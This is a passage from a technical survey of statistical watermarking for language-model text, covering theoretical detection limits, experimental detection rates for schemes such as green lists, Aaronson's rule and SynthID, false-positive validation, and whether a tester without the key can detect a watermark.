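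In their optimal scheme, each key is paired with at most one text, which is the only text the detector flags. If the key has such a text, the model writes it. Let ρ(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and α the permitted false positive rate. A random key is paired with x with probability ρ(x) or α, whichever is smaller, so any text a person writes without the key has at most probability α of being flagged. If ρ(x) is above α, the model must sometimes write x when the key is not paired with it, and the detector misses those cases. The total miss rate is the sum of ρ(x) − α over all texts with ρ(x) above α.

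*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model can produce three texts, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the permitted false positive rate is 1/4. The best watermark can catch 1/4 of all outputs through the first text, 1/4 through the second and 1/6 through the third. That adds up to 2/3, so it misses 1/3 of outputs.

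This limit explains why watermarks can't be detected reliably in short factual answers. If a model answers "Paris" 99% of the time and α is 1 in 10,000, any watermark goes undetected in about 99% of the model's answers. The limit also reproduces the last column of the table. With 14 choices between two equally likely options, every text has a probability below 1 in 10,000, so the miss rate is zero.

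Suppose every token is as predictable as "Kong" after "Hong", with a probability of 99% and a single alternative at 1%. The best possible watermark then needs 350 tokens, because shorter passages too often contain at most one unlikely token, and the model produces each such passage with probability above α. Aaronson's score needs 11,400 tokens on the same text.

Huang and colleagues prove that the best watermark needs a text length proportional to (1/h) log(1/h), where h is the average entropy per token. Earlier guarantees called for a length proportional to 1/h². If h falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the earlier guarantees require 100 times as much text and the optimum about 20 times as much. They derive this rate for tokens drawn independently from the same distribution, whereas in real text each token changes the distribution of the next. The rates also leave out constant factors, so they show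 how the required length grows but not whether a given 40-word passage is long enough.

In the optimal scheme, the designer knows how likely the model is to write each text, which is information that existing detectors don't have. He, Liu and colleagues compare two ways of supplying the random numbers that the generator and the detector share through the key. In the fixed case, the numbers always come from the same distribution, as in the schemes that companies use today. In the optimisable case, the designer may adapt the distribution to the model's output.

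The minimum miss rate is the same in both cases and is given by the formula above. The optimal detector needs the model's probabilities when the numbers are fixed and continuous, but when the numbers are adapted, a simple rule can reach the minimum without any information about the model. Fixed numbers that take only a limited set of values reach it under certain conditions, and sometimes only if the detector makes some decisions at random.

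The paper holds the false positive rate below α for every possible human text, and it also covers watermarks that may distort the model's output by a limited amount. Allowing more distortion lowers the minimum miss rate. The theorems show that optimal schemes exist but don't provide a practical way to run one. They assume that nobody paraphrases the output and that the designer knows the probability of every complete text, which nobody can list for a response of several hundred tokens. *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (2024) takes the more practical approach of applying such a rule to one token at a time and counting the positions where the token matches the one indicated by the key. It proves that the miss rate still falls exponentially with length.

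OpenAI's recent watermark, textGrain, shows that a company may choose a weaker signal. Under Aaronson's rule, the key completely determines each token, but textGrain limits the key's influence to a set share of the available entropy and leaves the rest to chance. The average probabilities stay the same.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculate how much text a detector needs. Let n be the number of tokens, Δ the probability that the model does not write its most likely token, and ε the share of tokens that still carry the watermark after editing. For very long texts, the best detector for Aaronson's watermark succeeds if nε²Δ is large. For textGrain in its basic form, nε²Δ² has to be large. If Δ falls to a tenth of its value, Aaronson's watermark needs ten times as much text and textGrain needs a hundred times as much. If editing removes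 half of the marked tokens, both need four times as much.

Adding up scores loses the advantage of Aaronson's watermark, because this sum test needs nε²Δ² to be large for that scheme too. For basic textGrain, the sum test detects the watermark whenever detection is possible, but its miss rate falls more slowly than the best possible test's. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that reaches the best rate by counting high scores at several thresholds and combining the counts. They also construct a toy watermark that leaves as much to chance as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain does not, so keeping some randomness doesn't have to make detection this much harder.

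### Marks that only work in bulk

A university may want to know what share of its essays came from a chatbot without identifying the students. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, designed a watermark for estimates like this. It is too weak to identify a single text but strong enough to estimate how common marked texts are.

The idea comes from randomised-response surveys, which ask about sensitive subjects such as drug use. Each person answers partly at random, so no single answer reveals much. The researchers know how much randomness they added and can subtract its effect from the overall result.

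In the new scheme, the software generates a complete response and uses the key to colour the whole response green or red, usually with equal probability. It returns every green response but returns a red one only with probability e^(−ε). Otherwise it discards the red response and generates another, up to 20 attempts in the experiments. For any key, the watermark changes the probability of a given response by at most a factor of e^ε. This guarantee is known as local differential privacy, and ε sets the privacy level.

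With ε = 1, the software returns about 37% of the red responses it generates. If the model has many possible responses, about 73% of marked texts are green, compared with 50% of unmarked ones, so a single green text has a likelihood ratio of only 0.73/0.5 = 1.46. The method takes little computing time because the software needs fewer than 1.5 attempts per response on average.

The overall share of green texts gives an estimate of the share that are marked. If 1,185 of 2,000 texts are green, the green share is 59.25%, 9.25 percentage points above the 50% expected if none were marked. If all were marked, the excess would be 23.1 points, so the estimated share of marked texts is 9.25/23.1, or about 40%.

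Han and Hashimoto tested the method on mixtures of 2,000 texts that language models had produced from web-text prompts. At ε = 1, 90% of the estimates fell within a band of about 7 percentage points on either side of its centre. At ε = 3, which gives less privacy, the band narrowed to about 3 points on either side. For mixtures of only 100 essays on a single prompt, at ε = 2, the mean squared error was 0.0113, or a typical error of about 11 points. An estimate of 20% would then be compatible with almost no marked essays or with 40%, so the method is of limited use for a single class.

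Predictable responses also make the estimate too low on average, and collecting more texts doesn't correct this. If the model gives the same answer every time, all attempts have the same colour, so generating another has no effect. In the experiments, short computer programs gave less accurate results than essays. Making more than half of all possible responses green can reduce the error in large samples, but it also increases random variation.

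The watermark is also fragile. The colour depends on the exact sequence of tokens, so changing one word gives the text a new colour at random.

The privacy guarantee covers each text separately. An observer who has the key and knows that many texts come from the same person can combine them, and the green-list formula then applies to whole texts instead of tokens. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.73, about 111 marked texts are enough to identify that person as a user of the model, with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a power of 90%.

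## Experiments: short-passage detection with the key

The length formulas assume a green share or a number of equally likely options. To test detection on real model output, researchers have an open model write several hundred watermarked passages of a fixed length and count how many the detector flags. They also run the detector on human texts to count false alarms.

### The first measurements

The earliest results date from 2023 and come from models that are now long outdated. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested green lists on OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022. They had it continue news articles under ordinary random sampling, with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary on the green list, which gave 507 passages of about 200 tokens (150 words). The detector caught 98.4% of them at z > 4, a threshold with a nominal false alarm rate of one in 30,000. It caught 76.7% with δ = 1 and 99.6% with δ = 5.

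On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green. The researchers estimate that the detector would miss about one passage in two million if every passage had average entropy, but in the experiment it missed 1.6%. All the misses were among the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy. In one, with a z-score of −1.13, the model had reproduced a sports report almost word for word, apparently from its training data. Another, with a z-score of 2.40, was full of match times in different time zones.

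Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *MARKMYWORDS*, measured how many tokens a detector needs. They had Llama 2 7B-chat write 296 book reports, short stories and fake news articles of up to 1,024 tokens. In each text they looked for the shortest opening stretch that the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 2%, and took the median length. They tuned each watermark so that it lowered the text's quality rating, given by another language model, by at most 1%. The median for the green-list watermark was 50 to 60 tokens, or about 40 words, at temperatures from 0 to 0.7. With Mistral-7B-Instruct it was at most 75 tokens.

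The 40-word figure is a median, so half of the texts needed more, and it allows a 2% false positive rate, or one false alarm in 50 unwatermarked texts. By the length formula, a median of 55 tokens at that rate corresponds to a green share of about 64%. With that share, detecting 90% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 320 tokens, or 240 words.

Looking for the shortest flagged stretch would also be unsafe as a detection procedure, because each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. With half the vocabulary on the green list and an exact binomial test, each check has a false positive rate below 2%, but about 5% of unmarked texts trigger a false alarm within their first 23 tokens.

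Piet and colleagues also tried tasks that leave the model less freedom. Paraphrasing or translating a given text doubled or tripled the number of tokens needed, and three-sentence news summaries were too short for detection. On programming problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 1, the detector recognised 40% of the programs marked with green lists and 58% of those marked with Aaronson's rule. The watermarks also reduced the share of tests the code passed, from 17.5% to 11% with green lists and 11.5% with Aaronson's rule.

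Green lists needed the fewest tokens up to a temperature of 0.7, and Aaronson's rule was slightly better at temperature 1. Piet and colleagues suspect that green lists did better at lower temperatures partly because the software adds δ to the logits before it applies the temperature setting. Aaronson's rule can only use the randomness that remains after the temperature is applied, which is very little at low temperatures.

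The benchmark includes a watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues (2023) that takes its random numbers from a fixed list instead of computing them from the preceding words. The software arranges the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and gives each token a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the token's probability. It then picks the token whose segment contains the next number on the list. Editing a word doesn't change the list, but the detector has to try every position at which the passage could have started, and each attempt adds a chance of a false alarm. In the benchmark, watermarks with fixed lists needed 20 to 200 more tokens than those with a context window.

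### Looking beyond the sum of the scores

More recent work has tried to improve detection on the same text by using a better detector. He, Shang and colleagues replaced the sum of the scores with goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a set of numbers follows a known distribution. In unmarked text, for example, Aaronson's r is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A chi-squared test can divide this range into ten equal bins, each of which should hold about a tenth of the tokens. The test squares the difference between each bin's actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results across bins. In marked text, too many values of r lie near 1, so the total is larger.

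The researchers had OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B continue 1,000 web texts and set the false positive rate to 1%. The table gives average detection rates for the three models and compares the chi-squared test with the best existing sum for each watermark. (The SynthID rows are for the variant with g-values between 0 and 1.)

| Watermark | Temperature | Tokens | Best sum | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
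| Aaronson | 0.3 | 200 | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Aaronson | 0.3 | 400 | 84.9% | 97.1% |
| Aaronson | 0.7 | 200 | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Kuditipudi | 0.3 | 200 | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| Kuditipudi | 0.3 | 400 | 72.9% | 96.4% |
| Kuditipudi | 0.7 | 200 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| SynthID | 0.3 | 200 | 41.2% | 63.6% |
| SynthID | 0.3 | 400 | 55.6% | 89.6% |
| SynthID | 0.7 | 200 | 97.2% | 96.7% |

At temperature 0.7, the goodness-of-fit tests and the sums performed almost equally well at 200 tokens. The goodness-of-fit tests made their large gains at temperature 0.3, mainly because of repetition. These models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, and each repeated phrase produces the same scores again. Identical scores fall in the same bin and increase the chi-squared total. With repeated scores removed, the goodness-of-fit tests performed about as well as the sums.

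This makes the gains doubtful evidence of a watermark, because unmarked text can also be repetitive. For the article that mentions "Barack Obama" thirty times, the chi-squared total over ten bins averages about 35 across keys, above the alarm threshold of 21.7 for a 1% false positive rate. Thirty identical scores inflate the chi-squared total whichever bin they fall into, whereas they raise a sum with some keys and lower it with others.

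He, Shang and colleagues measured false positive rates between 0.4% and 1.5% on 1,000 human web texts, which contain less repetition than model output at low temperatures. A stricter test would use unmarked output from the same models at the same temperature.

The sums in the table also show that extra length can add little. For Aaronson's watermark at temperature 0.3, doubling the passage from 200 to 400 tokens raised the detection rate only from 81.5% to 84.9%. If all passages were alike and the second 200 tokens held as much evidence as the first, the rate would have reached about 99%.

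In a separate experiment at temperature 1, the researchers deleted a fifth of the words from passages of 250 tokens. The best sum-based test still detected 99.5% of the passages with Aaronson's watermark and 94% of those with SynthID, and no goodness-of-fit test did noticeably better.

### Leaving out red phrases

Hong and colleagues keep the usual score but change which tokens it covers. Their method, signature filtering, first searches a training set of watermarked texts for short token sequences that are mostly red under the operator's key. An optimisation program then chooses a list of these sequences whose removal lifts as many training texts as possible above the threshold. If a new passage fails the ordinary test, the detector deletes the listed sequences and tests the rest again, as long as at least 30 tokens remain. In one example, this removed about half of the passage and raised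 its z-score from 1.63 to 6.67.

They tested the method on very weak watermarks in 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, with δ = 0.5 for green lists and a temperature of 0.3 for Aaronson's rule. The figures below are for a list learned from 1,000 texts and applied to 50,000, at a nominal threshold of z > 4:

| Text and watermark | Detected without filter | Detected with filter | False alarms with filter |
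|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, green lists | 9% | 83% | 6% |
| Program code, green lists | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Web text, Aaronson | 61% | 62% | 0% |
| Program code, Aaronson | 31% | 32% | 0% |

The paper also reports 99% detection for green lists on web text, with 17% false alarms. The researchers learned a new list from every batch of 1,000 texts and applied the lists to those same texts, so the result doesn't show how the filter would perform on new texts.

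A false positive rate of 6% is about 1,900 times the nominal rate. An operator willing to accept that rate could skip the filter and lower the threshold from 4 to about 1.6. If the z-scores of marked web texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the lower threshold would catch about 86% of them, slightly more than the filter does. Real texts vary more, so the figure is probably somewhat lower. For program code, the same calculation at a 1% false positive rate gives only about 65%, so the filter does seem to help there. Code contains many stock phrases, and Hong and colleagues suggest that the filter can remove these more consistently.

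The false alarms arise because the list depends on the hidden colours. If "the" is red after "of" under the operator's key, it is red in human writing too, so deleting the phrase also raises the green share there. The operator also has to learn a new list whenever the key changes. Short passages can easily fall below the minimum of 30 remaining tokens, since a filter that removes half of the text needs at least 60 to start with.

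### Rewriting a given text

Low entropy is an even bigger problem when the content is fixed in advance. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, researchers at Meta watermarked existing texts by having language models rewrite them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote English Wikipedia passages using Aaronson's rule, and they scored outputs of 400 to 600 tokens. The median p-value was 0.015 at temperature 0.8, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at temperature 1.0 and 7 × 10⁻⁹ at temperature 1.2. So at temperature 1.0, at least half of the passages would go undetected at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, even though they were about 375 words long.

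In a passage of 500 tokens, a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to an average score of about 1.17 per token, compared with 1 in unmarked text. A passage would have the same average if a third of its tokens were free choices between two words and the rest were forced. Such passages would need to be about 950 tokens long for the test to detect 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The theoretical length was 31 tokens when every position had four equally likely options.

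Programs left even less room. The researchers used short Python functions, which averaged 80 tokens in one collection and 180 in the other, and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At temperature 1.0, the detector caught 3% of the working programs that the 8-billion-parameter Llama had rewritten. At temperature 1.4 it caught 29%, but the share of programs that still worked fell from 92% to 71%. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the detection rate was 0% at every temperature tested, although at least 90% of its programs worked. (Broken programs can make a watermark look stronger than it is, since they often contain long repetitions.)

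Larger models also left weaker watermarks in literary text. They preserved the meaning better, but only small models reached very low p-values. Google's Gemma 3 models rarely did, because even the smallest produced output with very low entropy.

Skipping low-entropy tokens at detection helped little. Where it helped at all, the median gain in detection strength was at most 20%. One likely reason is that the detector estimated entropy from the rewritten text alone, so it could assign high entropy to a word that the original text had made nearly certain.

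### Are the false positive rates right?

Hong and colleagues tested a watermark that uses a single green list for all positions. At z > 4, the false-alarm rate should have been 0.003%, but before any filtering it was about 5% on unmarked programs. On web text it was close to zero. Programs repeat the same few tokens, which is especially harmful with a single list.

Scoring repeats only once removes this effect within a text, but not the bias of a key that happens to favour common phrases. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* gives the example of a key that raises the green share in human writing from 50% to 50.5%. With such a key, the false-positive rate grows with length. At a nominal rate of 1 in 10,000, the true rate would be about 1.7 in 10,000 for a passage of 200 tokens, 33 in 10,000 for a text of 10,000 tokens, and 29% for a book of 100,000 tokens. Short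 passages are therefore fairly safe from this bias, but repetition can invalidate a test at any length.

The Meta researchers chose the best of their 50 keys using only 100 unmarked texts, which are too few to distinguish good keys from keys that scored well by chance. The average p-values of the keys had a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.029 among equally good keys. A hundred texts are also too few to measure how often p-values fall below 1 in 10,000.

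The same researchers ran a follow-up check on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, which is enough for that, but they don't publish the counts. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a detector should flag about 150 of these documents, give or take 24.

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is at most 1 in 10,000 requires at least about 30,000 unmarked texts. If the true rate is p, the probability of no alarms in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n ≈ 30,000 for p = 1 in 10,000. This sample is enough only if the detector raises no alarms. If it raises one, the same conclusion requires about 47,400 texts.

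A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 will flag three of the 30,000 texts on average, so it will fail this check 95% of the time. One with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 will pass about 74% of the time. An early green-list test used about 500 human texts, and no alarms in a sample of that size would only show that the rate is below about 0.6%.

The sample also has to resemble the texts that people will submit. Testing on 30,000 news articles doesn't show what happens with bullet lists or code, and excerpts from a single website share too many phrases to count as independent. Scoring 1,000 texts with 30 random keys each requires fewer texts and can expose errors in the software or the formula, but it can't expose a bias in the one key that a company uses.

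### What carries over to current models

The theoretical lengths assume that every passage allows the same freedom in choosing tokens, and this is the assumption the experiments contradict most clearly. Suppose that 19 passages in 20 are 80% green and the last is a near-copy of a known text. The formula gives 63 tokens for 90% power on the first 19. Longer passages soon bring the overall detection rate to about 95%, where it stays because near-copies contain almost no free choices at any length. A realistic length for short passages therefore depends on how many near-copies people will submit.

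None of these experiments used a current commercial model. Providers don't publish the entropy of their models' output, and outsiders generally don't know the watermark's strength, the temperature or the other sampling settings. Model size is only a rough guide to entropy. Larger models left weaker watermarks in the rephrasing tests, but Piet and colleagues found more entropy in Mistral's output than in Llama 2's, although the two models have the same number of parameters.

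These unknowns matter more than the choice between detectors. With the same SynthID variant and models at 200 tokens, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the best sum's detection rate from 97% to 41%. Laboratory results can show how a detector behaves when the entropy is known, but measuring the detection rate for 40 words from a particular commercial model requires that model's own output and its provider's key.

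## Theory: what is lost when the pattern is unknown

A tester with the key can catch 90% of passages that are 75% green from 94 tokens (about 70 words), at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes the tester knows where the passage begins and ends, which tokens are green, and how many green tokens chance would produce. Without some of this knowledge, the tester may need a longer text or more computing power than exists, and in some cases neither would help.

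### An unknown place in the text

Suppose a student copies a 94-token watermarked passage into a 1,000-token essay. The tester has the key but doesn't know where the passage is. If they test the whole essay at once, the unmarked text dilutes the signal. The passage adds about 24 green tokens to the 500 expected by chance, but the alarm threshold is 59 above 500, so the test catches only about 1% of such essays.

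The tester can instead test every possible stretch of the essay. There are 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 of them, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. It works because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. Each stretch now has to pass at a rate of about 2 in 10 billion, which raises the threshold from 3.719 to 6.254 standard deviations. The length formula then gives

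n = [(6.254 × 0.5 + 1.282 × 0.433) / 0.25]² ≈ 217

The test of the whole essay would need a marked passage of about 313 tokens to have the same power. The figure of 217 is slightly too high, because overlapping stretches share most of their tokens and so tend to give false alarms together.

Running half a million tests instead of one only roughly doubles the length of text needed for detection, because the bell curve falls so steeply. The detection threshold grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tests. A document of 10,000 tokens contains 50 million stretches to test, but a marked passage of about 260 tokens is long enough to detect.

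*Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) reaches a similar result for watermarks that take their random numbers from a fixed list. The tester has to match an unknown place in the text with an unknown place in the list. For Aaronson's rule, the average signal in a block of B tokens must be large compared with log(N)/B, where N is the length of the text or the list, whichever is longer. The block therefore only has to grow somewhat faster than log(N).

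The test compares the highest score over all blocks with the highest scores that random keys produce, so it accounts for the search without a separate correction. To find the edges of a marked passage, the method tests overlapping blocks one after another. The p-values are close to zero inside the passage and spread evenly between 0 and 1 outside it, and a second procedure looks for the points where their distribution changes.

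The computing time for such a search depends heavily on how it is organised. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) timed detectors on a text of 256 tokens. The original detector for a fixed-list watermark took more than 13 hours, and their faster version of it took 34 minutes. Detecting their own watermark, which allows a simpler search, took 8 seconds.

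### A list of keys

Now suppose the tester knows where the passage is but has a million candidate keys, perhaps one for each customer of a company. At an uncorrected false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about 100 of these keys would match any human-written text. The Bonferroni correction lowers the rate to 1 in 10 billion per key, which raises the threshold to 6.361 and the required length to 224 tokens.

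Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, warn about systems that use a single watermark both to recognise machine text and to identify the user. These systems take the highest score over all user keys, so false alarms become more common as the number of users grows. The problem is worst in short texts. Fu and Russell propose reserving some tokens for a mark shared by all users and using the rest for each user's own mark.

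If each mark gets half the tokens, 188 tokens are enough to recognise the text as marked with 90% power, because the common mark has only one key. The other 94 tokens would identify the right customer out of a million only about half the time.

A tester could even consider every possible key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The formula then gives a required length of 882 tokens, but it uses the bell curve, which is inaccurate this far from the centre. The exact binomial distribution gives about 860 tokens, or roughly 650 words.

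| What the tester doesn't know | Number of tests | Marked tokens needed | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 94 | trivial |
| Place within 1,000 tokens | 500,500 | 217 | trivial |
| Which of a million keys | 1 million | 224 | easy |
| Place and key | 500 billion | 343 | feasible |
| Which of all 128-bit keys | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 860 | impossible |

Doubling the list of candidate keys requires only about six more tokens. In this example, a token of marked text provides 0.19 bits of evidence on average. Singling out one key takes 128 bits, and the false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 takes another 13.3. About 860 tokens provide 162 bits, which leaves a margin for the required power.

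So a two-page essay contains enough information to identify the key, but nobody could find it by trying every key. A million computers, each testing a billion keys per second, would need about 10¹⁶ years, nearly a million times the age of the universe. A weakness in the hash function could provide a shortcut. The tester would also need to know everything else about the watermark, including the length of the context window and the size of the green list.

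### An unknown direction

A tester who doesn't know the type of intervention has no such list, but can still measure many features of the text, such as the frequencies of 10,000 words, and look for any unusual combination of increases and decreases. Statisticians call such a combination a direction because it corresponds to an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature.

Assume the features vary independently and the tester has scaled each one to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 without an intervention. If the tester knows the direction, they can add up the features with matching weights. Random variations partly cancel in this sum, while the signal adds up. For a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a power of 90%, the signal has to be 3.719 + 1.282 = 5.0 standard deviations, so its square has to be 25.

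If the direction is unknown, an increase in one feature might cancel a decrease in another, so the tester uses a chi-squared test, which squares the features before adding them. Without an intervention, the total over d features averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The intervention adds its squared signal, λ, to that average. With 10,000 features, the standard deviation is 141, and λ has to be about 728 for the test to detect the intervention reliably, which is 29 times the λ needed when the direction is known.

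Since λ grows in proportion to the length of the text, the tester also needs 29 times as many tokens. The 94-token example becomes 100 tokens under the simplifying assumption that marked and unmarked text vary equally, so the comparison is as follows:

| Knowledge of the direction | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Known | 100 |
| Unknown, 100 features | 365 |
| Unknown, 10,000 features | 2,900 |
| Unknown, 1,000,000 features | 28,400 |

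When there are many features, the required length grows with the square root of d. Yuri Ingster and Irina Suslina cover this rate for bell-curve data in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Testing Under Gaussian Models* (2003). Paninski (2008), in *A Coincidence-Based Test for Uniformity Given Very Sparsely Sampled Discrete Data*, found the same growth for the related problem of testing whether a source chooses evenly among d categories.

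When every direction is equally plausible, no other test can reduce the amount of text needed on average, because the sum of squares is then the most powerful test on average. The tester can use less text only by searching for a narrower set of interventions. Someone who suspects a preference among 100 brands and ignores all other words can work with 365 tokens instead of 2,900, but will miss an intervention that affects only those other words.

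### Patterns that don't repeat

The chi-squared calculation still understates the tester's difficulty, because it assumes that the intervention shifts the same features throughout the text, while a watermark that depends on the preceding words shifts different features as those words change. With a window of one token and a vocabulary of 50,000, a green list assigns a colour to each of 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. With the four-token window of SynthID-Text, there are about 3 × 10²³ combinations of window and next token. A text of 1,000 tokens contains fewer than 1,000 of these combinations.

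If "sea" follows "the" once, the tester can't tell whether the key favoured it. The pair contributes +1 if the key did and −1 if it didn't. Squaring gives 1 either way, so the sum of squares is the same for all texts of the same length in which no pair repeats. A longer text mostly adds new pairs whose colours are also unknown.

When a context repeats, the word choices can be compared, because Aaronson's rule produces the same word again. If a text contained 14 repeated choices, each between two equally likely words, an unmarked model would produce the same word again in all 14 only once in 16,384 cases.

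The signal is much weaker if the key only raises the probability of one word from 50% to 75%. Two choices after the same window then agree 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% without the watermark. This difference of 12.5 percentage points is half the 25-point shift that the key produces in each choice, and the tester needs 394 repeated choices to detect it. The tester also has to be sure that both words would have been equally likely each time without the watermark, although the earlier text may have made one a better fit. Repeated-context masking removes even this signal within a text.

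For the same reason, weak signals from many texts help a key holder more than an outsider. In Han and Hashimoto's scheme, where each whole response has a colour, the key holder can count how many of 2,000 responses are green. An outsider can't do this, because they have 2,000 different responses and don't know the colour of any of them.

### One altered word

Some interventions leave almost all words unchanged. Suppose an intervention alters ten of a text's 10,000 positions. The tester scores each position for how unusual it is, and the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in unaltered text. At an altered position, the mean is μ. The sum of all scores has a standard deviation of 100, so the ten altered positions stand out in it only if μ is at least about 50. The tester does better by looking at the highest scores instead.

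Donoho and Jin (2004) study this problem in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*. Let n be the number of positions, and let a fraction n^(−β) of them carry a signal of μ = √(2r ln n). A larger β means fewer altered positions, and a larger r means a stronger signal at each. For very large n, detection is possible if r exceeds this boundary:

- β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾
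- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1

Below the boundary, every test does practically no better than guessing. Above it, a test called higher criticism succeeds without knowing β or r. It counts the scores above each of many thresholds, compares each count with the number expected by chance, and uses the largest standardised excess.

With ten altered positions among 10,000, β is ¾ and the boundary is at μ = 2.1. With a single altered position, μ has to be about 4.3, because the highest of 10,000 ordinary scores is close to 4. Both values of μ hold in the limit of very long texts. A test that looks for one altered position by its score needs μ to be about 6.9 to reach 90% power at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

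An ordinary word rarely provides such a strong signal. Suppose the operator forces the model to write "overcast" at a place where it would otherwise have done so 30% of the time. Any text with the word at that place is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as likely with the intervention as without it, and texts without the word there are impossible under the intervention. A test is therefore at most 3.3 times as likely to flag a text with the intervention as without it.

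The power of any test is then at most 3.3 times its false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the test would detect the intervention at most once in 3,000 cases. This limit applies even to a tester who knows the model's exact probabilities, the position and the forced word.

For 90% power, the model's ordinary probability of writing the word at that position must be at most 1 in 9,000. If the tester doesn't know which of 100 positions to check, a Bonferroni correction lowers this limit to about 1 in 900,000. When the choice is between "grey" and "overcast", both words are far more probable than that, so nobody can find one such change in one text. The tester would need many texts in which the operator makes the same change.

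### Why a single text may reveal nothing

A short proof shows that a single text gives a tester without the key no evidence of a distribution-preserving watermark, even if the mark affects every word.

Let P(x) be the probability that the unmarked model writes the text x in response to some prompt. Let Pₖ(x) be the probability with key k, and let w(k) be the probability that the company drew this key. By definition, the watermark leaves the average over keys unchanged for every text:

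Σₖ w(k) Pₖ(x) = P(x)

A keyless test is any rule that raises an alarm with some probability φ(x) when it receives the text x. The rule may use the prompt, the model and a complete description of the watermark, but it can't use k. Its false positive rate is the average of φ(x) over unmarked texts:

Σₓ φ(x) P(x)

Its power is the average over keys and over the texts that the model writes with each key. Since φ(x) doesn't depend on the key, the order of the sums can change:

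Σₖ w(k) Σₓ φ(x) Pₖ(x) = Σₓ φ(x) Σₖ w(k) Pₖ(x) = Σₓ φ(x) P(x)

Averaged over the possible keys, the detection rate equals the false positive rate. A test that flags 5% of unmarked texts also flags 5% of marked texts, so it does no better than flagging texts at random. The test may do better with some keys, but it does correspondingly worse with others.

Wang and Shang prove that the condition is also necessary. If averaging over keys changes the probability of even one text, some test has an advantage, such as one that flags only the texts that the watermark makes more common.

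Many watermarks preserve probabilities one token at a time, which also preserves the probability of a whole sequence as long as no context repeats or the software masks the repeats. Suppose the model writes "calm" with probability 0.4 and then "and" with probability 0.5. A fraction 0.4 of keys leads to "calm". Because the next window is new, its number is independent of the previous one, so half of those keys then lead to "and". The two words together have probability 0.2, as in unmarked text. The same argument applies to any number of tokens.

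This result does not rule out searching through all 128-bit keys, which could in principle find a watermark in a long enough text. The proof assumes a new random number at every position, but the key contains only 128 random bits, which the hash function stretches into as many numbers as the text requires.

Under Aaronson's rule, each key leads to exactly one response to a given prompt, so there are at most 2¹²⁸ marked responses. An unmarked model that writes 860 tokens, with two bits of entropy per token, can produce about 2¹⁷²⁰ responses. With unlimited computing power, a tester who knew the prompt could list all marked responses and flag only those. Unmarked text would almost never be on the list.

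With a short key, the exact statement therefore weakens to one about tests that are feasible to compute. If no feasible program can tell the hash function's output from random numbers, no feasible test without the key can have power noticeably above its false positive rate on a single text. Otherwise, someone could use the test to tell the hash function from true randomness.

### Undetectable watermarks

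The proof covers one text, but a tester can usually send many prompts. Wang and Shang point out that green lists, Aaronson's rule and the fixed-list watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues are all detectable in principle from many responses. Aaronson's rule is indistinguishable from ordinary sampling only as long as no two responses share a context window, and a tester can choose prompts that make them share one.

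Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a stricter standard. The tester can send as many prompts as is computationally feasible, choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, and query the unmarked model for comparison. Only the key is secret. The watermark is undetectable if every feasible test raises an alarm with almost the same probability for the marked and the unmarked model.

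"Feasible" means that the computing time grows no faster than some power of the security parameter λ, which corresponds to the key length. The difference between the two alarm probabilities must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ², and every other inverse power of λ as λ grows.

In the simplest construction, the software generates a complete response and uses the key to compute b bits from it. If all b bits are zero, it returns the response; otherwise, it generates a new one. The detector checks whether the bits are all zero, which happens by chance with probability 2^(−b). For b = 14, this is 1 in 16,384, but the software needs about 16,384 attempts per response.

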